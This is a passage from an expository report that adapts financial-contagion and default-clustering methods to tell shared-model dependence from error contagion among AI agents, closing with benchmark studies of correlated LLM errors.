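where u and v are the agents' own separate troubles. In calm times, let f and u each have a variance of 0.5 and v a variance of 0.82. The correlation is again 0.30. Then the variance of A's failure rate grows tenfold, as before, while the agents respond to f exactly as they always did. A reliable correction would return 0.30 in every case.

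| What made A's rate more variable | Crisis correlation | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| The shared flaw only | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| The shared flaw and A's own troubles, in equal proportion | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| A's own troubles only | 0.09 | 0.03 |

An investigator who applied the correction in the first case would conclude that the link between the agents had strengthened. In the second case the correction is too large and could hide a real change. If the agents had become more sensitive to the flaw and the crisis correlation had reached 0.65, the corrected value would still be only 0.26, below the calm value.

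Economists disagreed about this second kind of error. In *Some Contagion, Some Interdependence*, Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia (2005) re-examined the Hong Kong crash with a sample of 17 countries. For plausible values of the variance specific to Hong Kong, the existing tests could not reject unchanged links for 16 of them. Their own test, which allows for such variance, found shift contagion for at least five. In an earlier version (2002), they blamed the "no contagion" result on arbitrary and unrealistic restrictions on that variance. Their objection seems right, since some of the turbulence in Hong Kong's market must have been specific to it. But their count depends on how much of it was, which nobody observes directly.

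Later work has not settled the matter. Bua and Trecroci (2017), in *International Equity Markets Interdependence*, studied monthly returns in six rich countries from 1970 to 2016. The markets' average correlation with a global index rose from about 0.65 in the late 1990s to nearly 0.9 after the 2008 crisis. They attribute most of the increase in turbulent periods to larger common shocks, and found little change in how the markets responded. However, Maugis (2014), in *Event Conditional Correlation*, found that increased risk alone could not explain how companies in the NASDAQ-100 share index moved together in 2007–2011. The two studies use different data, so they could both be correct.

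Maugis also generalizes the correction in a way that would suit AI. Suppose the investigator can measure a third quantity, z, that affects both agents. If its variance grows by the factor 1+δ while the links stay the same, the correlation between A and B becomes

(ρ_AB + ρ_Az ρ_Bz δ) / √[(1 + ρ_Az² δ)(1 + ρ_Bz² δ)]

where each ρ on the right is a correlation over the whole record. For z, an operator could run a fixed sample of recent customer messages through the bare base model every day and record how often it errs. If A and B have a correlation of 0.30 with each other and 0.5 with z, a tenfold rise in the variance of z should raise their correlation to 0.78. A correlation well above that would require another explanation.

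The original correction requires failure rates for both agents over a long calm period and a reasonably long crisis, and the investigator must know which agent the trouble started in. If no hidden condition affects both agents, the correction can distinguish a link that grew stronger from one that carried a larger shock. It can't distinguish shared-model dependence from contagion, because contact that passes on errors at a steady rate leaves the corrected correlation unchanged, while a shared flaw can raise or lower it. Maugis's version requires a good daily measure of the suspected common shock, and can separate that shock from the other causes taken as a group.

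### Using changes in variance to recover the links

Changing variance can also be useful. Rigobon (2003), in *Identification Through Heteroskedasticity*, uses it to estimate influence in both directions. (Heteroskedasticity means that the variance differs from one period to another.) Rigobon traces the idea to Philip Wright, who sketched it in the appendix of a 1928 book on animal oils. For the two agents, the model is

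y = βx + η and x = αy + ε

Here β is A's influence on B, α is B's influence on A, ε is trouble that begins in A, and η is trouble that begins in B. The method assumes that ε and η are unrelated.

Records from one period provide three numbers, the variance of each failure rate and their covariance. The model has four unknowns, α, β and the variances of ε and η, so many combinations fit the records equally well, including some with influence in only one direction. A second period in which the variances of ε and η have changed, but α and β have not, provides three more numbers and adds only two unknowns, which gives six equations for six unknowns.

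Because ε equals x − αy and η equals y − βx, and the two are unrelated, each period must satisfy

(1 + αβ) cov(x,y) = β var(x) + α var(y)

Suppose the records look like this:

| | Calm | Crisis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of A's failure rate | 1.04 | 10.04 | 9.00 |
| Variance of B's failure rate | 1.25 | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| Covariance | 0.70 | 5.20 | 4.50 |

Data from the calm period alone would fit β = 0.67 and α = 0, or β = 0 and α = 0.56. Using both periods gives β = 0.5 and α = 0.2. The equations also allow β = 5 and α = 2, which only swaps the labels on the two kinds of trouble. The investigator can rule out that solution by assuming that a one-point rise in one agent's failure rate raises the other's by less than a point.

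The method works only if the variances change in different proportions. If the variances of A's troubles and B's troubles both grew tenfold, all three numbers would also grow tenfold, and the second equation would repeat the first.

It also assumes stable links, so it can't test for shift contagion. An investigator who knows that only A's troubles became more variable can test stability separately, using what Rigobon calls the determinant of the change in the covariance matrix. This is the product of the changes in the two variances minus the square of the change in the covariance, and it is zero if the links are stable. In the table, 9.00 × 2.25 − 4.50² = 0. The test can be weak, although Rigobon describes it as powerful. If A's influence on B had risen from 0.5 to 0.8 in this crisis, the result would have been only about 0.05, which a month of daily records could not distinguish from zero.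 Rigobon knows of no satisfactory method for estimating the links and testing their stability together. That matters for agents that might defer to each other more under stress, as in Nagaraj and Lee's theorem.

### Adding a hidden common shock

The method as described so far doesn't account for the shared base model. Rigobon's 2003 article also discusses unobserved common shocks, and counting equations and unknowns gives the minimum data needed to account for them.

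With two agents and one common shock, the two links between the agents and B's sensitivity to the shock relative to A's are three unknowns that stay fixed across periods. Each period adds three more unknowns, the variances of A's troubles, B's troubles and the shock, but only three equations. There are therefore always three more unknowns than equations, and two agents are never enough to solve for them all, no matter how long the records are or how often the variances change.

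Dungey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about two markets observed before and during a crisis. They show that a change in how both markets respond to a common factor fits the variances and covariances exactly as well as contagion in both directions does.

Three agents have six possible links and two relative sensitivities, or eight fixed unknowns. Each period provides six equations and adds four variances, for a net gain of two. The investigator therefore needs at least four periods with different variances. In general, for N agents and one common shock, the number of periods S must satisfy

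S ≥ 2(N−1)(N+1) / (N² − N − 2)

For two agents the denominator is zero, and for three agents the formula gives four periods. The ten refund agents would need three periods. Having that many periods is necessary but may not be enough, because periods with similar variances add little information. The formula also assumes only one common shock. There would be two if the ten agents shared both a base model and a cloud region, and some responded more to one than the other.

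A map of contact reduces the number of unknowns considerably. Suppose agents A, B and C run on one base model, A can send messages to B, and no other contact exists. C then serves as a comparison, since it has the shared flaw but receives nothing from A. In every period,

cov(A,B) = k cov(A,C) + β var(A)

where k is B's sensitivity to the shared flaw relative to C's, and β is A's influence on B. Two periods give two equations for k and β. For example, say the variance of A's rate goes from 2 to 5, its covariance with C from 1 to 4, and its covariance with B from 1.2 to 3.9. The solution is k = 0.6 and β = 0.3. If messages from A had no effect, the covariance with B would have quadrupled along with the covariance with C, to 4.8.

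Of the financial methods in this section, this one comes closest to separating contagion from shared-model dependence using ordinary records. It needs failure rates for at least three agents, several periods with clearly different patterns of variance, and preferably a reliable list of which agents can reach which others. The links and sensitivities must stay constant throughout, so a model update partway through the record would be a serious problem. The method also can't identify the common shock. A flaw in a base model and a fault in a shared data centre enter the equations in the same way, and only records of which agents use which model and data centre would distinguish them.

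Bua and Trecroci used a related approach for their stock markets. They estimated how strongly each return in a pair responded to common shocks in calm and turbulent months, then checked whether the ratio of the two returns' responses changed between those periods. A larger shock that travels through unchanged links raises both responses in proportion, so their ratio stays the same. For AI agents, a changed ratio would suggest that one of them had become more sensitive to a shared condition. But if a flaw in the base model worsened equally for every agent, the ratio would not change, and the investigator would attribute the failures to a larger shock.

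### Counting days when several systems fail badly

Correlations and slopes average over all days, good and bad. A firm may care only about the bad days, and AI systems may have a fault that appears only in extreme conditions. In *A New Approach to Measuring Financial Contagion* (working paper 2000, journal article 2003), Bae, Karolyi and Stulz studied days when several emerging markets had extreme returns at once. They defined contagion as joint extremes beyond what linear models of how shocks spread could explain.

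The same idea can be applied to the refund agents. An agent has a bad day when its failure rate is among the highest 5% in its own record, and the test counts how many of the ten agents had a bad day on each date. If the agents were independent, there would be no bad days on about 60% of dates, one on 32%, two on 7%, and three or more on 1%, or about four dates a year. Twenty dates in a year when three or more agents had a bad day would be a clear sign of dependence.

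Bae and colleagues then used a *multinomial logistic regression*, a model that predicts which of several categories an outcome will fall into. Here the categories would be the number of agents with a bad day, and the model for each category k would be

log[P(k)/P(0)] = aₖ + bₖz + cₖw

where P(k) is the probability of that category, z is a measured condition, such as the share of unusually difficult requests, and w is the number of bad days in another group of agents. If c for "three or more" is 0.7, each additional bad day in the other group doubles the odds of three or more against none, when z is held fixed.

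Bae and colleagues found that regional interest rates, changes in exchange rates and the volatility of stock returns predicted joint extremes in daily returns in the 1990s. They found mixed evidence that markets crashed together more than they soared together. A condition that precedes joint extremes does not necessarily transmit them from one market to another. High volatility, for example, may come from a common shock, from contagion, or from both.

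Rigobon objects to all methods that infer links from the probability of joint extremes. An extreme day may begin with trouble in A, trouble in B or both, and many combinations of α and β produce the same probabilities. The coefficient c has the same weakness. If the two groups of agents share a base model, bad days in one group will predict bad days in the other even without contact between them. Rigobon instead suggests a *quantile regression* to check whether the relationship between two markets differs between small and large shocks, or between rises and falls. That would detect a fault that appears only under extreme conditions, but it would not show whether the fault arose in a shared model or through contact.

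For AI systems, a regression on joint extremes needs a long record, because even ten agents would have only a few independent coincidences a year, and developers may replace the base model before enough of them accumulate. It also needs measurements of the common shocks the investigator suspects, such as outages and changes in customers' requests, to estimate how much of the clustering they explain. Separate counts for agents on different base models could then show whether the remaining clustering occurs mainly among agents on one model. If it does, and those agents have no contact with each other, a shared model becomes the likelier explanation, although similar prompts or fine-tuning data could produce the same pattern. If they do have contact, daily counts can't establish whether the cause is the shared model or contagion, because they don't record which agent failed first.

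## Timing and count tests from the study of company defaults

Serious AI failures are discrete, rare and dated, which makes them more like company defaults than changes in share prices. Share prices change every minute, so an economist can calculate a correlation from a single month of trading. A company defaults only when it misses a payment to its lenders or files for bankruptcy. *Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2007) covers 2,770 US non-financial firms from January 1979 to October 2004 and records 495 defaults, never more than 12 in a month. If a refund agent pays a fraudster a large sum or deletes a customer database, its owner will also have a date to record, with long quiet periods before and after.

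A company that defaults usually leaves the sample, but a retailer can repair a failed agent and put it back to work. The methods need only small changes to handle repeated failures, though a repair may affect how likely the agent is to fail again.

### Independence after allowing for known risks

Many companies default in recessions, and nobody needs contagion to explain that. Economists therefore ask whether companies default together more often than their known risks imply. They describe a company's risk by its *default intensity*, the chance of default per unit of time for a company that has survived so far. An intensity of 0.02 a year means a chance of about 2% over the next year. Das and colleagues used estimates from this model:

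λᵢ(t) = exp(β₀ + β₁Dᵢ(t) + β₂Rᵢ(t) + γ₁r(t) + γ₂M(t))

Here λᵢ is the intensity of firm *i*. D is its distance to default, roughly how far its assets exceed its debts relative to how much the assets fluctuate. R is the return on its shares over the past year, r is the interest rate on three-month US government debt, and M is the past year's return on the S&P 500 share index.

The null hypothesis is that defaults are independent once we know the intensities. Economists call such defaults *doubly stochastic* or *conditionally independent*. All the intensities may rise together in a recession, but given the intensities, knowing that one firm has defaulted must not help us predict whether another will.

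To test this, Das and colleagues divided time into bins with equal expected numbers of defaults, so the bins are shorter when risk is high. Suppose that, based on the requests it receives, a large fleet of refund agents is expected to have one serious failure a week in ordinary times and four in the week after a big sale. A bin with four expected failures then covers either four ordinary weeks or the one week after the sale, so the sale doesn't change the expected number of failures per bin.

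In general, the new clock shows the sum of all the intensities accumulated so far:

U(t) = ∫₀ᵗ Σᵢ λᵢ(s) ds

where the sum covers the firms that have not yet defaulted. On this clock the sample as a whole always has an intensity of one default per unit of time. Under the null hypothesis, the waits between defaults are therefore independent and last one unit on average. It follows that the number of defaults in a bin of length c has a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent rare events. Its variance equals its mean, so both should be c. If defaults cluster more than the intensities imply, some bins will contain too many and others too few, and the variance will exceed c.

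Das and colleagues found too much variance at every bin size they tried.

| Expected defaults per bin | Number of bins | Average defaults found | Variance found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 230 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 116 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 77 | 6.3 | 10.4 |
| 8 | 58 | 8.3 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 46 | 10.4 | 20.1 |

Fisher's dispersion test measures how likely the excess is to arise by chance. Its statistic is W = Σ(Xₖ − c)²/c, where Xₖ is the number of defaults in bin *k* and *c* is the number expected in each bin. Under the null hypothesis, W should be about one less than the number of bins. For bins of eight, it should have been about 57 but was 107. A value that high would occur by chance in about one in 10,000 samples.

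The measured risks nevertheless explained most of the clustering. A test of the waits between defaults gave a result 11.5 standard deviations from the null hypothesis in calendar time, but only 3.5 on the new clock. Das and colleagues calculated that an extra correlation between firms of 1% to 4% would account for the remaining clustering. For rough comparison, they cite a study that put the total correlation at about 14% between industries and 20% within them.

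### What the rejection leaves open

The test assumes that defaults are conditionally independent and that the intensities are correct, so a rejection means that at least one of these assumptions is false. Any of three problems would produce crowded bins: the intensities omit a risk that could have been measured, they omit a risk that nobody can observe (which economists call *frailty* when many firms share it), or defaults cause other defaults.

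Das and colleagues looked for a variable missing from their model. They found that more firms defaulted than the model predicted when growth in US industrial production was low. But after they added this growth to the intensities, their tests still rejected the null hypothesis, and the result for waiting times fell only from 3.5 to 3.25 standard deviations.

They also found that crowded bins tended to follow crowded bins. For bins of four or more, each extra default in one bin predicted about 0.3 extra in the next. A bin of ten covered nearly seven months on average, so whatever was missing from the intensities must have lasted a long time. A slowly changing hidden condition could produce this pattern, and so could contagion that takes many months to work, but a burst of contagion lasting only a few weeks could not.

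Some cases are hard to classify as frailty or contagion, even in principle. Das and colleagues mention Enron and WorldCom, whose collapses revealed accounting irregularities that other firms might share. Lenders may then raise their estimate of another firm's risk even though its condition hasn't changed. That is frailty, because the first default only revealed a weakness. But if the lenders then refuse to renew a sound firm's loans and it fails as a result, the first default has helped cause the second.

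### Better risk measures

Two later studies found that better intensities could remove most or all of the excess. Lando and Nielsen (2010), in *Correlation in corporate defaults*, used nearly the same default histories with a different list of risk factors, and the tests no longer rejected independence. An extended version of their article, in Nielsen (2011), *Essays on Correlation Modelling*, covers 2,557 US industrial firms and 370 defaults from 1982 to 2005. Lando and Nielsen replaced the short-term interest rate with the gap between ten-year and one-year rates. They also added industrial production and each firm's total assets, share of debt due soon, and ratio of cash and other liquid assets to short-term liabilities.

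A small excess is harder to detect with fewer defaults. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the tests still rejected the model with the original risk factors in the smaller sample. The evidence for excess clustering therefore depended heavily on which risks the model included.

Kramer and Löffler (2010), in *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence*, found that more than half of the 414 defaults in their data fell around the 1st or the 15th of a month. Companies often default by missing an interest payment, and about 80% of the US corporate bonds that Kramer and Löffler checked pay interest on those dates. If a model spreads the risk evenly over the month, this bunching will look like dependence, especially in small bins. Records of AI failures could bunch in the same way if many firms run their agents in a nightly batch or review their logs on Mondays.

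They also re-estimated the intensities every month from the previous five years of data, as a bank would have had to do at the time. With both changes, most of the tests no longer rejected independence. Only the test of waiting times still did, which they attribute to the model predicting too many defaults overall.

Kramer and Löffler re-estimated the general level of risk every month, which makes their result weaker evidence against frailty than it seems. If a hidden condition raised all firms' risk for several years, the estimates would gradually rise to include it, and later defaults would seem to match expectations. Re-estimation is good for forecasting, but it means the test could miss a slow hidden cause. Kramer and Löffler themselves say that their results don't make contagion or frailty irrelevant.

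### Contagion that passes the test

Lando and Nielsen also showed that the test misses contagion that acts through a variable included in the model. Suppose refund agent A gets stuck in a loop and slows down a shared database, which raises agent B's chance of failing from 10% to 30% a week. If the investigator's model includes the speed of the database, B's intensity rises as soon as the slowdown begins. The clock then runs faster, and the timing of B's failure is consistent with the model. The failures pass the test for independence even though A's failure helped to cause B's.

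The same thing can happen with companies. One firm's default may reduce the value of another's assets, and if the intensity depends on asset values, the rescaled time already accounts for that loss. Nielsen explains that the rescaled defaults will follow a Poisson process whenever the intensities are correct and no two firms default at exactly the same instant, even if there is contagion. The test therefore mainly checks whether the intensities are correct. Adding more risk factors makes a model more accurate, but it also gives contagion more ways to act through the intensities, where the test can't detect it.

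Finding this kind of contagion requires studying the risk factors themselves. Lando and Nielsen used regressions to check whether firms' finances worsened after other firms had defaulted. They found some effect on distance to default but none on firms' liquid assets. The effect on distance to default doesn't prove contagion, because the bad news that pushed one firm into default may also have lowered the value of others. An operator of the refund agents could check whether the database slows down after an agent fails, and whether that agent's queries account for the slowdown.

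They also added past defaults directly to the intensities, using a *Hawkes process*, the standard self-exciting model. Past defaults added no explanatory power once the model included the facts about each firm. When they studied credit-rating downgrades instead, controlling only for the state of the economy, they found that downgrades did become more likely after a default. They warn that this may reflect how rating agencies behave.

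Before starting their study, Lando and Nielsen read the explanations that Moody's, the rating agency, recorded for each default. The typical reasons were heavy debt, falling sales or lawsuits, and almost none of the explanations mentioned the failure of a company outside the same corporate family. Even the best-known example of contagion is ambiguous, because the first company to fail was the majority shareholder of the second. When the Penn Central railway went bankrupt on 21 June 1970, it no longer had to pay other railways for the use of their railcars, although they still had to pay Penn Central. The Lehigh Valley Railroad, which Penn Central controlled, went bankrupt three days later. Lando and Nielsen's data exclude defaults within one corporate family that fall less than a month apart.

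These explanations are good evidence against simple domino effects, in which one firm fails because another did not pay it, but weaker evidence against indirect contagion. A company that failed because its lenders became nervous after someone else's default would probably still appear in the records as having too much debt.

### Hidden factors that look like contagion

Duffie, Saita and colleagues (2006; journal version 2009) kept conditional independence but added frailty, a hidden factor that changes randomly over time and affects every firm's default intensity. Each firm's intensity also depends on its own measured risks and the measured state of the economy. The researchers inferred the factor's likely values from the defaults that the measured risks failed to explain. For US non-financial firms from 1979 to 2004, including the factor greatly increased the estimated clustering of defaults.

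Frailty can make failures look contagious. Suppose an operator doesn't know a fleet's true failure rate. Experience with similar fleets suggests two failures a month, and the operator gives it about as much weight as two months of records, or four failures. If the first month brings five failures, a standard estimate is total failures divided by total months, or (4 + 5)/(2 + 1) = 3 a month. With only two failures, the estimate would have stayed at 2. Each failure raises the forecast by a third of a failure a month, and each quiet week lowers it again. A self-exciting model would forecast the same rise and fall, yet no failure here has caused another. *Financial Mathematics ’08*, a news report on early research into the two mechanisms, notes that both produce self-exciting patterns but that the effects of frailty are purely informational. The urn example showed the same ambiguity for systems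 that fail in turn.

A hidden factor, or frailty, can also be interpreted in more than one way. In the discussion slides *Exploring the sources of loan default clustering using survival analysis with frailty*, Schwenkler says that frailty was at first mostly a statistical artefact, a residual for whatever the observed factors could not explain. Later researchers interpreted it as contagion through information, because investors who see one firm in distress may become less willing to finance others. On that interpretation, part of the estimated common factor is an effect of earlier defaults. The AI counterpart might be a widely reported failure that prompts attackers to try the same wording on other shops' agents.

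### Estimating contagion and frailty together

A model can include measured risks, frailty and contagion at the same time. A simple version gives the whole group this failure intensity:

λ(t) = exp(a + bX(t)) + Z(t) + Σ κe^(−δ(t−tₖ))

The first term contains the measured risks X. Z is the hidden common factor. The sum covers every earlier failure, at times tₖ. Each failure raises the intensity by κ when it happens, and the increase then fades at rate δ. If κ is zero, the model has no contagion, and all the clustering must come from observed and hidden common factors.

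Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018) applied this reasoning to US company defaults in *Exploring the sources of default clustering*. They rejected the hypothesis that defaults are correlated only because of observed and hidden common factors, and found strong evidence that contagion is also a significant source of clustering. After they accounted for observed factors, hidden factors and contagion, no significant clustering remained.

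This conflicts with Lando and Nielsen, whose own self-exciting model showed no contagion. Part of the difference may come from what each model controls for. If a default harms other firms by damaging their finances, a model that includes each firm's finances will attribute the harm to that damage, while a model without them will attribute it to the earlier default. Lando and Nielsen's results fit this explanation, since self-excitation appeared only when they left out data on individual firms. Their exclusion of closely timed defaults in the same corporate family also matters, because contagion is most likely there.

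Any estimate of κ also depends on assumptions about how the hidden factor behaves. Contagion raises the intensity suddenly at each failure, and the increase then fades. A slowly drifting factor can't reproduce that pattern well, so precise dates help separate the two. But a factor that can jump may reproduce it very well. Slow drift is often a reasonable assumption for economic conditions but often not for AI systems, because a developer can change the base model under thousands of agents in an afternoon. If the investigator doesn't know about the update, the first few failures after it will seem to have caused the rest.

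### What the branching ratio measures

The branching ratio, which Nagaraj and Lee used for cascades, also measures the strength of self-excitation. Suppose each failure initially adds κ = 0.06 failures a day to a fleet's failure rate, and this addition decays at a rate of δ = 0.2 a day, halving about every three and a half days. The branching ratio is then κ/δ = 0.06/0.2 = 0.3, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes over time.

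Those follow-on failures can cause others. One original failure leads to 0.3 direct successors, 0.09 at the next step, 0.027 after that, and so on. The average cluster therefore contains

1 + 0.3 + 0.3² + 0.3³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.3) = 1.43 failures

Of every 100 failures, about 70 are original and 30 are follow-ons. If the statistical model is right, cutting all contact between the agents would prevent those 30. The other 70 might still cluster because of a shared base model or a common shock.

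Cluster sizes vary widely around the average. If the number of direct successors follows a Poisson distribution, 74% of original failures cause no others. Fewer than 2% of clusters contain five or more failures, and about one in 1,700 contains ten or more. Contagion of this strength would therefore poorly explain ten retailers' agents failing in the same week. With a branching ratio of 0.9, the average cluster would contain ten failures. At 1 or above, the average grows without limit as the fleet gets larger.

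An estimated branching ratio is reliable only if the rest of the intensity is modeled correctly. If a fleet's underlying failure rate doubles for a month and the model has no term for this, the extra failures will raise κ, and some of the common shock will be counted as contagion. The operator will then overestimate how many failures cutting the links would prevent.

### When only yearly totals are available

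Self-exciting models require the time of each failure, but long default records often contain only the number of companies that a rating agency covered each year and the number that defaulted. With such records, contagion can be detected only from the shape of the distribution of yearly defaults, meaning how often quiet, moderately bad and terrible years occur. Mori tested three models of that shape on Moody's counts for the 104 years from 1920 to 2023, which average 2,573 companies and 40 defaults a year.

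The Vasicek model has only a common factor. Each company has a score

Yᵢ = √ρ F + √(1−ρ) εᵢ

where F is the state of the economy that year, εᵢ is the company's own luck, and both come from a standard normal distribution. The company defaults if its score falls below a threshold, which is set so that a fraction p of companies default on average. The larger ρ is, the more the companies depend on the economy. In Mori's estimates for all companies, p is 1.18% and ρ is 0.136. The default rate is then about 0.7% in a typical year and 5% in a bad one, when F is −2. Given F, the companies default independently.

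The Davis–Lo model has contagion that accumulates. Each company first defaults by itself with probability p. Each of these original defaults then brings down each surviving company with probability q. If there are k original defaults, a survivor fails with probability

1 − (1−q)ᵏ

With q = 0.1, one original default gives each survivor a 10% chance of failing, two give 19% and three give 27%. Refund agents that send each other bad information one to one would behave somewhat like this, since an agent that hears from more failed agents is more likely to fail.

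In the Torri model, only some original defaults are infectious, and some companies are immune. The threshold for contagion is one infectious default, which brings down every survivor that isn't immune. Further infectious defaults have no effect. The retailers' shared list of trusted customers could work the same way. One false entry would mislead every agent that doesn't check it, and a second copy of the entry would make no difference.

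Mori compared the models by their log-likelihood, a measure of how probable each model makes the observed counts. An increase of 1 means the counts are 2.7 times as probable. The common-factor model fitted best of the three in every class of company. For all companies together, its log-likelihood was 30 higher than Davis–Lo's and 294 higher than Torri's. The fitted Davis–Lo model is also implausible because it implies about three original defaults in an average year, each causing nearly ten more, and Lando and Nielsen found almost nothing like this in the explanations they read.

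But a model with both a common factor and contagion could still fit better than one with a common factor alone. Mori tested this by adding each kind of contagion to a baseline model with only the common factor. As a check, Mori also tried a more flexible common factor without contagion. The table gives the improvement in log-likelihood over the baseline. Speculative-grade companies have low credit ratings, and investment-grade companies have high ones.

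| Companies | Cumulative contagion added | Threshold contagion added | More flexible common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Speculative grade | 16.4 | 8.4 | 1.5 |
| Investment grade | 1.6 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

More complicated models always fit at least as well, so an improvement must be large enough to justify the extra parameters. The stricter of Mori's two standards requires an improvement of more than about 2.3 per extra parameter. Cumulative contagion adds one parameter and easily meets this standard for all companies and for speculative-grade ones, but not for investment-grade ones. Threshold contagion adds two and meets it only for speculative-grade companies, where it does much worse than cumulative contagion. The more flexible common factor adds three and never meets it.

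Threshold contagion is easy to mistake for a common factor. In a year with an infectious default, every surviving company has the same raised chance of failing, and the survivors otherwise fail independently. A year of bad economic conditions would produce the same distribution of default counts. Cumulative contagion gives the distribution a more distinctive shape because it produces many different levels of damage.

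Even where cumulative contagion improved the fit, it explained little of the variation. For all companies, year-to-year changes in the underlying default probability accounted for about 58% of the variance, and contagion within the year for 9%. Adding contagion to the model also lowered its estimate of defaults in very bad years. With the number of companies held constant, the worst 1% of years in the data had at least 141 defaults. The corresponding figure was 170 in the common-factor model and 136 in the model with contagion.

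### Doubts about the century of counts

The improvement of 17.5 for cumulative contagion makes the data about 40 million times as probable, but it nearly vanishes when the model is fitted to shorter periods. For all companies, Mori's separate fits give an improvement of only 0.1 for 1950–1979 and 1.9 for 1980–2023. For speculative-grade companies, the improvement is practically zero in both periods. These periods leave out 1920–1949, so some of the evidence may come from the Great Depression. Shorter records also contain less information, but the two periods together cover 74 of the 104 years and show hardly any of the improvement.

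One possible reason is that the Davis–Lo model ties the default rate to the number of companies. Each original default can bring down any other company, so a company in a larger group faces more sources of infection. Its average chance of default is

p + (1−p)[1 − (1−pq)ⁿ⁻¹]

where n is the number of companies. With Mori's estimates for the Davis–Lo model by itself, this gives 0.5% for 860 companies and 1.9% for 4,276. Those are the average numbers that Moody's covered in the two periods, and the actual default rates were 0.3% and 1.7%. The common-factor model ignores the number of companies, so it has to treat the difference between the periods as luck. Some of the apparent evidence for contagion may therefore come from the fact that Moody's covered more companies, and riskier ones, in the later period.

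The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. If a firm grows from 100 agents to 1,000 and gives them harder tasks, the failure rate per agent will rise along with the number of agents. A model in which more agents means more contagion will fit those records well even if the agents never communicate. An investigator should compare periods with similar numbers of agents and similar tasks, or add task difficulty to the baseline.

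### How long time bins create correlation

Yearly totals have another weakness, shared by any count of failures over a long period: they can raise the correlation between agents' failures even when the agents have no contact. Suppose two such agents each fail in a given month with probability 1% in good conditions and 5% in bad ones. Good and bad conditions are equally common and last for years, and given the conditions, the agents fail independently within any month. The correlation is 0.014 if an investigator records whether each agent failed in a month, and 0.15 if the investigator records only whether each failed at some point in the year.

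The correlation grows because the difference in failure risk between good and bad conditions builds up over a year. The chance of at least one failure in a month is 1% in good conditions and 5% in bad ones, but over twelve months it is 11% and 46%. If conditions changed at random every month, good and bad months would mostly cancel out within a year, and the yearly correlation would be only 0.012. Longer bins therefore raise the correlation only when conditions last.

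*Temporal Coarse-Graining of Latent Default-Probability Paths Generates Effective Default Correlation* (Mori, June 2026) demonstrated this with monthly default counts from the rating agency Standard & Poor's for 1981 to 2021. Its basic model has a hidden default probability that changes gradually, with half of any disturbance gone after about 13 months. Given that probability, companies default independently each month. This model alone reproduced most of the variation in the counts at every bin length from one month to a year.

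Mori then added a second source of dependence within each bin, either a Vasicek factor or Davis–Lo contagion, and fitted the models separately to bins of different lengths. The table gives the share of the variance due to the added dependence in each fitted model.

| Length of bin | Vasicek factor | Davis–Lo contagion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4% | 2% |
| 6 months | 8% | 4% |
| 12 months | 36% | 15% |

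All the rows come from the same defaults, so the companies can't have become more contagious from one row to the next. The models' expected predictive accuracy also got worse relative to the basic model's as the bins became longer. The added terms were absorbing changes in the default probability within each bin.

Mori's remedy is to estimate the hidden probability for each month, combine the monthly values into yearly ones, and then measure the remaining dependence. With 12-month bins, the Vasicek share falls from 36% to 0.6% and the Davis–Lo share from 15% to 0.3%. The predictions also appear to improve, but this is weaker evidence because the monthly values are estimated from the same defaults that the model then predicts.

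This result casts further doubt on contagion in the 104 years of yearly counts, where the remedy can't be applied because there are no monthly records. It doesn't rule contagion out, because if a default takes several months to harm other companies, the harm appears in the monthly model as a lasting rise in the hidden probability. Mori acknowledges that contagion on a finer time scale may be part of what moves that probability.

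The length of the bins should therefore match how fast errors spread between agents. Agents that exchange messages can pass on an error within seconds, so even daily bins may be too long for them. An error that spreads through a shared list may take days to reach every agent, because each is affected only when a listed customer asks it for a refund. With hourly bins, that contagion would appear as a sequence of failures across many bins, and a test applied only within each bin would miss it. Keeping exact times lets an operator try several bin lengths, while the order of failures within a month can't be recovered from monthly totals.

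## How often models that never interact make the same errors

Records from deployed systems mix common causes with contagion, and the tests on company defaults had to separate the two afterwards. Researchers can avoid that problem by testing each model alone on the same questions. No model sees another's answers, so no error can spread during the test. If two models still make the same errors more often than chance would produce, there must be a common cause.

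Distillation can pass errors from one model to another before the test, so even tests that keep the models isolated count these inherited errors as having a common cause.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took most of their data from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Hugging Face's leaderboard provided 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM leaderboard provided 71 models' answers to 14,042. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated a quarter of the 1,800 pairings by hand.

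For every pair of models on each leaderboard, the study measured how often the two chose the same option when both were wrong. HELM's questions have three wrong options, so random picks among them would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, random picks would agree 12.7% of the time, and the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time.

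Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find out which pairs agreed most.

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, nothing in common | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Accurate models therefore tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies built them. The architecture figure may partly reflect ancestry, since many open models with the same architecture are fine-tuned from one base model. Company names are an unreliable guide to ancestry. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models, but an undisclosed common ancestor would explain the match.

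The 60% figure is how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both failed, though it is easy to misread as how often both failed. Tieman and Markou (2026) separate the two measures in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For example, if at least one of two models is wrong on 300 questions, both are wrong on 120, and they give the same wrong answer on 72, then the joint failure rate is 120/300, or 40%, and the rate of agreement on errors is 72/120, or 60%. A retailer that uses one agent to check another cares about both figures, because even when both agents are wrong, different answers reveal a problem.

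The résumé ratings are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues subtracted the human rating from each model's rating, and these differences had a correlation of about 0.65 between typical models from different companies. But the differences for each résumé all use the same human rating, so if the person judged one résumé too harshly, all 20 models will seem to have overrated it.

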